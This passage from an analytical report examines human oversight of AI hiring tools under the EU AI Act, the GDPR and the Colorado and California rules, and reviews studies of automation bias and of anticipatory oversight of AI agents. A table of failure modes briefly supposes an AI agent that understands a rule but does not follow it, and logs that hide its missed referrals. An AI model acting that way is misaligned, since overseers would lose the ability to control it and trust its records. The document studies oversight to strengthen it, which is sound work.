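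The Act places these duties on companies and puts no separate duty on the recruiter. If he ignores every warning, an authority would ask what the provider and employer had done to prepare him. It could find that they had complied, even though he had rejected our applicant without opening her application.

For remote biometric identification, the Act goes further by barring deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 1 per cent of false matches would pass both checks. In practice the figure would probably be higher, since both people might struggle with the same blurred photograph, or the second might know what the first had decided.

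This double check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the areas where a false match can do the most damage. Hiring tools do not require a second checker.

### The recruiter under both laws

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an employer has to comply with both once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. How closely the two laws' requirements match depends on what the recruiter actually does.

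| Arrangement | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter reads each application, knows the tool's limits and often disagrees with it. | Does not apply, because the decision is not solely automated. | Probably satisfied. |
| He reads each application carefully, but nobody has told him about the error with career breaks. | Probably does not apply. | Probably breached, because he does not understand the tool's limits. |
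| He approves every recommended rejection within four seconds. | Probably applies, under the 2018 guidelines or the *SCHUFA* ruling. | Depends on whether he had the training, authority and support to do otherwise. |
| The tool sends rejections itself, while a trained manager watches and can stop it. | Applies, so the employer needs one of the three exceptions. | Could be satisfied if the manager can intervene effectively. |

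In the second arrangement, Article 22 does not apply because the recruiter makes the decision conscientiously, so the applicant loses the right to contest it under that article. She may still lose the job because of the tool's error if he trusts its summary of her work history. The AI Act addresses this problem better because it requires the companies to prepare him for the tool's weaknesses.

The last arrangement has the opposite problem. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 may protect people better than someone who only approves decisions. That may well be true of a tool that repeats the same mistake, because a supervisor who looks at hundreds of results can see a pattern that is invisible in a single application. But the supervisor may never look at our applicant's case, whereas Article 22 would entitle her to have a person consider it if the employer relied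 on a contract or consent.

American states have written their own tests of when a person's involvement counts. In Europe, an employer would be safest having a recruiter decide each case properly and someone else check the overall results.

### What "effective" can mean without an error rate

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, to reduce its risks "substantially". They admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" and the result depends on the technology, the person and the circumstances.

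A single figure could also hide a serious failure. Take 1,000 qualified applicants, of whom 100 have had long career breaks. At the error rates in the provider's tests, the tool gives low scores to 15 of these 100 and to 45 of the other 900. Suppose the recruiter corrects all 45 errors in the second group and none in the first. He has corrected 75 per cent of the tool's errors, but the applicants with career breaks are no better off than they would be without his review. He may also introduce new errors by rejecting qualified people whom the tool had scored correctly.

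Counting how often the recruiter overrides the tool would not solve this. Baum and Laux point out that an attentive overseer who sees no reason to intervene makes no difference to that decision, although he would have stopped a bad one. In the records, he can look the same as someone who was not paying attention. An employer could learn more by secretly adding invented applications with known scoring errors to the recruiter's queue and counting how many he corrects. The Act does not require such a test, and recruiters might reasonably object to it if their managers also used the results to judge their performance.

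An overseer also needs some independence from the system. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary intelligence, where the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine, from hybrid intelligence, where the machine has partly shaped how the person sees the problem. They describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that he or she uses its criteria for a dangerous case even when overriding it. After two years with the hiring tool, our recruiter might have come to see career breaks as a bad sign, and would then be poorly placed to notice that the tool penalises them unfairly.

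He also has to keep the decisions moving while watching critically how they are made, and these two jobs conflict. Baum and Laux do not rule out giving both to one person, but recommend adding other layers of oversight. Someone else could compare rejection rates each month, and a third person could check that the employer follows the law. Baum and Laux also suggest showing overseers where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark. For example, the recruiter could assess 50 applications without scores and compare his choices with those of a colleague who has never used the tool.

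Baum and Laux insist that oversight as such is always corrective, but under the heading "Human oversight" the Act includes a check that two people must complete before anyone can act on a biometric match. This is not a contradiction, because Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms. But the heading suggests that lawmakers consider a mandatory check before action a legitimate form of oversight when a single mistake could be serious enough.

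### Setting limits for AI agents in advance

A scoring tool is hard to oversee, but it produces only one score for each applicant. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to handle one application. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people cannot oversee such systems only by reacting to what the systems do. There is little point in having an agent if someone has to approve every step, and a person who looks only at overall patterns may not see harm until after it has happened.

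In the main example, an agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. She cannot check each action, but she cares about confidentiality and about how the agent treats students and collaborators.

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the reasons it gave for its choices, and revises the agenda for next time. They call this anticipatory oversight and present it as an addition to live intervention, since the agenda determines when the agent has to stop and ask.

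The idea draws partly on how managers delegate. A manager sets goals and limits, lets an employee do the work and assesses the results. But an employee also picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues, and the manager can check in conversation whether the employee understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on either with an AI agent, so they have to write down much more of what they want.

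This includes the broader purposes behind a task. Baum and colleagues distinguish immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction but still drive in a way that conflicts with its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A hiring agent could read every CV accurately and reply to everyone politely, yet fail to give people with unusual careers the fair chance the employer wants them to have.

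An agenda for the hiring agent might bar it from treating time out of work as a lack of ability. It might also require the agent to refer anyone with a break of a year or more to the recruiter, and to stop if it rejects these applicants much more often than others.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which this can fail:

| Stage | What could go wrong in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Specification | The employer forgets to include people who worked part-time while caring for relatives. |
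| Translation | The agent takes "career break" to mean a gap between two jobs, and overlooks people who are out of work now. |
| Compliance | The agent understands the rule but does not follow it. |
| Inspection | The logs do not show which applications the agent should have referred, so nobody notices the mistake. |

The original error in our case could also stop the referral rule from working, because an agent that misreads our applicant's dates may not detect her career break. The employer would again do better to ask about breaks on the application form, and could use ordinary software to refer applications that report one to the recruiter.

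Baum and colleagues also discuss moral luck and the illusion of control. Two employers might write identical limits with equal care, but only one receives an application that exposes a gap in them. It seems unfair to judge that employer more harshly. An employer might also feel in control because it has written 50 rules, without knowing how well the agent follows them. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results even when not at fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. Answering here means giving reasons to the people affected, which is less than accepting blame.

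The agent's task determines whether oversight has to shift to limits set in advance. The case for this shift is strongest for the research group's correspondence, where many small actions add up and no single one is obviously decisive. A hiring agent's work ends in a rejection, which is easy to identify and important enough to justify a pause. The employer could set limits for the earlier steps and still require the recruiter to make the final decision.

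Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is arguably compatible with Article 14, but that article also requires that overseers can override the system's output in any particular situation and interrupt the system while it is running. Advance limits would therefore need to be combined with a way to intervene. They also would not exempt the employer from Article 22, because if the agent rejected our applicant by itself, the decision would still be solely automated, however carefully someone had written its instructions beforehand.

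## Proof of human judgment in Colorado and California

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado employer that shows a recruiter an AI score will have to either prove that the recruiter made up their own mind or comply with the state's duties on automated decisions. California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, but they apply only when people have little real part in a decision.

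### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing, credit and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that an output does this if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law covers tools that guide or assist a decision as well as tools that make one.

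Under that wording alone, the state might have to prove what a recruiter was thinking. The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026 as 4 CCR 904-6, shift that burden to the employer. In the adopted text, quoted by Staney, Rule 6.2 presumes that an output materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The score of 38 appeared on our recruiter's screen four seconds before he clicked "approve", so the presumption applies.

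The employer can rebut it with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output. That person must also have had enough time, the authority to conduct a separate review, and expertise in the subject. The employer can add evidence that its decision was inconsistent with the output.

In a hiring example in Rule 6.3, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

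The employer can fairly easily document the recruiter's time, authority and expertise by keeping records of his workload, permissions and training. Independent analysis is harder to document, because a record that he opened an application does not show that he read it. He could write a short reason for each rejection, but at one minute each, 900 rejections would take 15 hours, and he could still paste the same sentence into every file. Few employers are likely to have better evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision, although companies routinely measured how fast recruiters worked.

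The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, so an employer that can't rebut it has not necessarily discriminated or done anything else wrong. The employer can give applicants the notices and review that the law requires. This may also be safer, because the employer must notify applicants before it knows how carefully the recruiter will read their files.

The law still has gaps. According to the workplace compliance company KPA, it excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. If the provider removed the score and the tool only summarised each CV, the summary could give our applicant two years of experience instead of nine. The recruiter could reject her because of that error, and she might have no rights under this law.

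### California's threshold

California's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, this means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
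- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's rules also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's law. They apply only to businesses covered by California's main privacy law. These businesses have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such size limit and also applies to non-profit organisations.

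The evidence needed to rebut Colorado's presumption resembles California's definition of human involvement, although Colorado's threshold looks much lower. In both states, the rules may not apply to an employer whose recruiter carefully considers the whole application and has the power to disagree with the score. The burden of proof is still an important difference, because Colorado's presumption stands if the employer kept no records of a careful review.

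The states may also differ when a company combines human and AI scores. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft included a sample disclosure for a rejected candidate whose AI score had counted as much as the scores from the employees who did the interviews. The drafters evidently thought the law could cover such a decision. In California, the interviewers' involvement would probably keep it outside the rules.

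If nobody has told our recruiter that the tool underrates people with career breaks, he arguably doesn't know how to interpret a score of 38, and California's rules could apply even though he read the application. But his knowledge of recruitment may still satisfy Colorado's requirement of subject-matter expertise.

### Three versions of the hiring decision

Suppose the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply. The results depend on what the recruiter does:

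| The recruiter's conduct | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| He looks only at the ranking and rejects our applicant. | Covered. The employer has no evidence of independent analysis. | Covered. He did not review the other relevant information. |
| He also reads her application, then rejects her. | Covered unless the employer can prove that he did an independent review and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. | Probably not covered, if he understands the score and has the authority to change the decision. |
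| He reads the application of someone the tool ranked near the top, and rejects her anyway. | Covered unless the employer rebuts the presumption, but his disagreement with the tool helps it do so. | Probably not covered, on the same conditions. |

The last case involves a different applicant because the tool gave our applicant a low score. If the recruiter had disagreed with it, he would have advanced her, and she would have had no rejection to challenge.

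A recruiter's disagreement with a ranking is useful evidence of human judgment, but it can mislead. A recruiter might reject a highly ranked applicant to make room for a friend, without reading either person's application. That would show he had the power to ignore the ranking, but not that he analysed anything. If employers start counting disagreements as proof of good review, they may encourage recruiters to disagree occasionally just to create a record of it.

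In the second case, our applicant could lose her rights under both laws even though the score still affected the recruiter. He might have read about her nine years of experience but given it less weight because he had already seen her score of 38. Colorado's rule helps her more than California's because the employer has to produce evidence of what the recruiter did. But that evidence would show a careful review, and probably not how much the score had influenced it.

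### The applicant's rights in Colorado

Suppose the employer cannot rebut the presumption and the recruiter rejects our applicant on 1 March 2027. Her first right applies before that date. The employer must give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses the tool, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice is enough, and the insurance publisher IRMI says it can be a link reasonably close to where the person deals with the employer. The careers page where she applies would be an obvious place for it.

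The employer has 30 days after the rejection, until 31 March, to send her a disclosure. It must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain her rights and how to request more information, including the tool's name.

The August draft would have required the disclosure to give the main reasons for the outcome and any score they were based on. A reference to the employer's "internal standards or policies" would have been too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough. The adopted wording may differ. Even under the draft, our applicant might have learned only that the employer had rejected her because of a score of 38 based on her length of employment. She could not have known from this that the tool had counted two years instead of nine.

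In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill makes a similar point in a comment filed with the state. Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision, because people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill also proposes keeping records of what human reviewers considered, which would help an applicant who suspected that a reviewer had merely confirmed the first answer.

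If our applicant requests more information on 31 March, the employer must answer within 15 days, by 15 April. She may also request the personal data that the tool used and have factual errors corrected. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. So she can have the two years corrected to nine, but she can't demand that the employer change the 38.

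To get the rejection itself reconsidered, she needs to ask for meaningful human review. The employer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review.

If she asks on 15 April, the employer has until 30 May, which is 90 days after the rejection. She could save 15 days by requesting the review as soon as the disclosure arrives, but she would not yet know about the misread dates. Either way, as with a review under the GDPR, someone else may already have the job. The right is likely to be more useful to a rejected loan applicant, since the bank can usually still lend the money.

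### The "commercially reasonable" limit

Colorado employers must provide this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The adopted rules give some guidance on the phrase, but its effect will depend on how the Attorney General and the courts apply it.

If 300 of the 900 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the work takes 100 hours. A large company could probably manage that, but a charity with five employees might not. It would be reasonable to give the charity more leeway, or to let it concentrate on applicants who identify a factual mistake.

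But the limit could also excuse the employers that most need checking. An employer buys a screening tool largely because it does not want to pay someone to read 1,000 applications. If it can refuse reviews because reading applications is expensive, the right to review will be weakest where the tool has most completely replaced human work. The employer should at least have to compare the cost with what the applicant stands to lose, and show why it could not have planned for some reviews when it bought the tool.

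### California's notices and appeals

Where California's rules apply, applicants get more information at the start. The employer must notify them no later than when it collects the information the tool will process. The notice must explain how the tool works, which categories of personal information affect its output, how the employer uses that output and what role a human plays. It must also tell applicants about their rights to opt out and to access information.

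The right of access covers the output and how the technology processed the person's information to produce it. Our applicant could use it to learn her score and perhaps discover the error in her work history. The automated decision rules do not give her a right to correct that error, though California's privacy law has a separate right to correction.

Businesses must also let people either opt out and have the decision made another way, or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Under a large exception for hiring, a business need not offer either option if it uses the technology solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

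The provider would probably say that our tool does this. But the tool's higher error rate for people with long career breaks suggests that it may not work well enough, and it may also discriminate unlawfully against women. The applicant might have a good argument that the exception does not apply, but to make it she would need test results that the provider holds. An employer that had never asked for those results could sincerely believe that it owed her no appeal.

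### Objections from businesses and consumer groups

Business groups objected to Colorado's threshold well before the state adopted its rules. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that the threshold was much lower than California's and that ambiguities in the law could disrupt routine employment decisions. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output.

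The problem with this proposal is that a reviewer can have full authority without using it. If the employer used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the law would not apply to that use as long as the recruiter had been free to disagree, even if he approved every recommendation within four seconds.

Lawyers for employers had noticed how much the presumption would cover. Fisher Phillips (2026) explained that the August draft also mentioned outputs that set a threshold or restrict the available options. Those words fit a common hiring practice in which software hides every application below a certain score, so the recruiter never sees those applicants.

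In October Crenshaw asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to match the statute. Seeing a score is different from being influenced by it, and an employer with a careful recruiter but poor records could fail to rebut the presumption. But the employer controls those records, and an applicant usually has no access to them. Requiring the employer to produce the evidence seems fairer than requiring the applicant or the state to find it, particularly when failure leads to notices and a review instead of an automatic penalty.

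Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asked that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules were published, or that the state allow staged dates or a grace period. At the hearing on 26 October, groups from banking, technology and other industries raised similar concerns about timing and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

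The Attorney General's office had already responded to earlier requests for more time in the cover letter to its draft of 6 October. It said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while organisations adapted. Crenshaw objected that the office had not defined those words and that a promise of discretion would not bind it later. His request for a longer period is reasonable, because the state adopted the rules only six weeks before they were due to start and employers can't easily recreate evidence of reviews they didn't record at the time. But he recognised that the office might lack the power to postpone the duties, and in that case he wanted it to write the enforcement policy into the rules.

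Until 2030, Colorado's Attorney General must generally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the law. This grace period has exceptions, and Crenshaw wanted the rules to make clear that isolated mistakes do not count as "knowing" or "repeated" violations.

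Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of its lawyers testified at the October hearing. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, so if the employer ignores our applicant's request for a review, she depends on the Attorney General to act. An employer might also wait for a notice from the state before fixing its procedures.

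Defenders of the law can answer that it preserves existing rights under anti-discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, as IRMI's guide to enforcement and liability explains. Our applicant could still bring a discrimination claim if she had grounds for one, and the disclosure might give her useful evidence. But someone whom the tool misjudged for a reason unrelated to sex, race or another protected characteristic may need the review most, and may have no other legal claim if the employer refuses it.

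### The xAI lawsuit and the hold on enforcement

The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but on 3 December Staney reported that the adopted rules were not yet final and that enforcement was on hold because of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's earlier AI Act, and the US Department of Justice filed a complaint as well. According to KPA, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that Act on 27 April. The legislature then replaced it, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May. KPA concluded that the replacement had removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect.

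Later reports suggest otherwise. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended, and Staney says the hold will last until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. It is unclear how an order about the old Act applies to its replacement, so an employer that treated the hold as permission to ignore the new duties would be taking a risk.

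The hold matters more because applicants cannot sue under the law themselves. If it is still in place in March 2027 and the employer sends our applicant no disclosure, the only official who can enforce her right to one may have to wait for the judge before acting.

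## How well people oversee AI systems

Colorado and California excuse employers from some duties if a recruiter really reviews each application, and the AI Act relies on overseers to handle risks that remain after the provider's work. These rules assume that careful reviewers will notice a tool's errors. Reviewers also need to leave the tool's sound recommendations alone, because overriding them can create new errors.

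### When review adds errors

Suppose the hiring tool recommends advancing or rejecting each of 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of them wrong. The recruiter reviews every application and corrects 60 per cent of these errors, or 30. He also overrides 4 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, or 38. The 20 errors he missed and the 38 he added make 58, eight more than if he had approved every recommendation.

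This recruiter catches most of the tool's errors and accepts 96 per cent of its sound recommendations, so he may seem good at his job. But there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, which gives him many more chances to do harm than good. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its sound recommendations that he wrongly overrides. For this recruiter, review helps only if the tool is wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time.

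| Tool's errors in 1,000 applications | Errors he misses | Errors he adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 112 |

The reviewer therefore has to be better when the tool is more accurate. If the tool made 50 errors in 1,000, the recruiter would have to correct 76 per cent of them to fix as many errors as he introduced, or reduce his wrong overrides to about 3 per cent.

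The employer could also have the recruiter concentrate on the applicants the tool most often misjudges. In the provider's tests, the tool gave low scores to 15 per cent of qualified people with long career breaks. Among 100 such people, the recruiter would correct nine of the 15 errors and add three or four, leaving nine or ten. Among the other qualified applicants, for whom the tool's error rate was 5 per cent, he would add more errors than he corrected.

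These totals count all errors equally. If the recruiter advances an unqualified applicant, the interview may reveal the mistake, but a qualified applicant he rejects has no second chance. Suppose 40 of the tool's 50 errors are wrongful rejections, and all 38 of the recruiter's new errors are unqualified applicants he advances. He then saves 24 qualified applicants from rejection, and the employer holds 32 more unnecessary interviews. Many employers would accept that trade, and so would the qualified applicants.

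### Evidence from recruitment

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from the daily work of recruiters in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Between April 2023 and July 2025, they used the list for 37,070 of the jobs in the study and ignored it for 21,695.

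The researchers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the software's list and 0.85 for those who used it. Recruiters who used the list partly corrected the software's bias when they chose from it, with a ratio of 0.79. They then searched for more candidates themselves, and the ratio for those candidates was 0.88.

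The recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, partly by how difficult a job looked, so the list may not have caused the improvement. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. It does not know whom employers hired, so the study cannot show whether the more balanced selections contained better candidates. These recruiters could also look beyond the software's suggestions, whereas our recruiter mostly accepts or rejects a recommendation about someone who has already applied.

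*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results from an online experiment with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were qualified white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control its bias.

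For high-status jobs, participants without AI recommendations favoured the white candidates 49 per cent of the time. That share rose to 75 per cent when the AI was about as biased as some real language models, and to 90 per cent when it recommended only white candidates. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, the share fell to 9 per cent. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor tended to shift their choices towards them.

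The four main candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI on one job was not choosing a weaker candidate. The discrimination was in the pattern across many choices, which is hard to see from a single shortlist. Most participants were not professional recruiters, but the researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

In 2023, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of an investment to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The professionals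 then chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

Some professionals chose alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade.

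The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination.

But the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those who had its advice earned no more than those who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The professionals therefore made both mistakes in the arithmetic above, rejecting much useful advice while still letting biased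 advice affect whom they chose.

Wilson's participants may have followed the AI more closely because they had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another. The European professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand and compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. A low rate of agreement with its tool is not enough to reassure an employer, since the tool may still be changing which applicants succeed.

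### How often officials override scores

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns American judges, who have used risk scores for years. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a study of the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Other studies in the review found that judges often overrode AI recommendations.

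The judges might have made many of the same decisions without the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that in a randomised trial of the same assessment, showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

That paper also summarises Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. These overrides were not necessarily errors, since a judge might accept that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think that his age is a reason for mercy. The employer in our case could find it just as hard to tell whether an override was an error if a recruiter knowingly chose someone with less experience because he thought she deserved a chance.

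Override rates can also change. The Virginia judges used the scores less over time, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions research from Kentucky in which judges adjusted to a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. An employer that checked its recruiters only in the month after buying a tool might misjudge how often they override it.

Whether overrides improve decisions seems to depend on who makes them and what they know. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made better use of additional information about the case. The study included only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites less favourable evidence from Hoffman and colleagues, who studied 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who made more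 exceptions to the test results tended to end up with worse hires.

Staff can sometimes detect a faulty score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child protection hotline whose software had displayed some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. Information from the calls gave them a way to notice that a score made no sense.

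### Earlier reviews and later findings

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He also thought the policies made it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials could point to the human overseer as a safeguard. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight would work, before they introduced the algorithm.

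Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

The newer evidence from recruitment roughly fits this pattern. The Danish recruiters achieved a better gender balance than the software, and did better still when they used its list. In the Italian and German experiment, the AI was better at choosing productive applicants, and the professionals wasted much of that advantage. These studies measured different things, so they test the earlier finding only loosely. But they suggest that an employer should find out how well its recruiter and its tool each perform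 alone before deciding how to combine them.

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An employer might reasonably keep a slightly less accurate human review because applicants can ask the recruiter to explain a decision, or because the tool's errors fall mainly on one group. The employer should then defend the review on those grounds, without assuming that it also reduces errors.

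### Why oversight fails

Poor oversight has several causes, and a remedy for one may do little about the others.

Automation bias is the best-known weakness in human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may miss a problem because an automated system did not flag it, or may act on a system's bad advice. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the design of the software and whether people have to account for their decisions.

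Requiring more effort from people who check an AI's work can make their oversight worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

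If our recruiter can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to override it, the employer is giving him a reason to approve. Colorado employers that want written evidence of independent judgment would do better to request a short reason for every decision, including approvals.

People may also relax when a tool is good. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters with a higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". The table above may therefore make accurate tools look better than they are, because it is based on recruiters staying equally alert as errors become rarer.

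Even an alert recruiter can have too little time. A recruiter with 20 hours for 1,000 applications can spend 72 seconds on each. Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to resemble the pressure on real recruiters, but did not test a longer one. In the Danish data, when recruiters worked without the list, the ratio for women was 0.69 among the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.81 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny explains the rise, though they did not test this by giving recruiters more time.

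Extra time may not help reviewers who lack information. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals and the generic AI had the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals had no independent way to catch a mistake. Our recruiter can find the misread career break if he opens the CV, but not if he sees only the tool's summary.

He also gets little feedback. Some of the European professionals complained in later interviews that they never learned whether AI-supported decisions were correct. In recruitment, an employer eventually discovers that it hired someone unsuitable, but rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. A recruiter could spend years wrongly rejecting people with career breaks and never see evidence of his mistake.

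Formal authority to override an AI tool may not be enough if using it damages a recruiter's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employers not set speed targets that penalise overrides. The professionals interviewed after the European experiment put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so a recruiter might accept a biased tool because he thinks management wants him to. But Hoffman's results suggest that greater freedom to override will not help a recruiter who lacks the knowledge to use it well.

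Finally, people can lose the skill they need. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of examinations, compared with 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. A recruiter who reads scores all day might also become worse at reading CVs, and more training in how the tool works would not restore that ability.

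### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so just appointing an overseer does not count as success. Their framework, set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, came from a 2025 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy discussed how oversight could work better.

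The framework sets three conditions for noticing a problem and two for doing something about it. For our applicant, whose nine years of experience the tool recorded as two, they would mean the following:

| Condition | What the recruiter needs |
|---|---|
| Available information | His screen shows the employment dates from her CV next to those the tool extracted. |
| Detection | He notices the difference, even after reading 300 other applications. |
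| Interpretation | He realises that the tool has misread her CV and that she is not a weak candidate. |
| Capability | He has the skill, permission and willingness to overrule the score. |
| Feasible intervention | He can do so before the rejection goes out, without falling behind on his other work. |

He will correct the error only if all five conditions hold. If each held independently for 90 per cent of the tool's errors, he would correct about 59 per cent of them, much like the recruiter in the opening example. So an employer could do fairly well on every condition and still have disappointing oversight.

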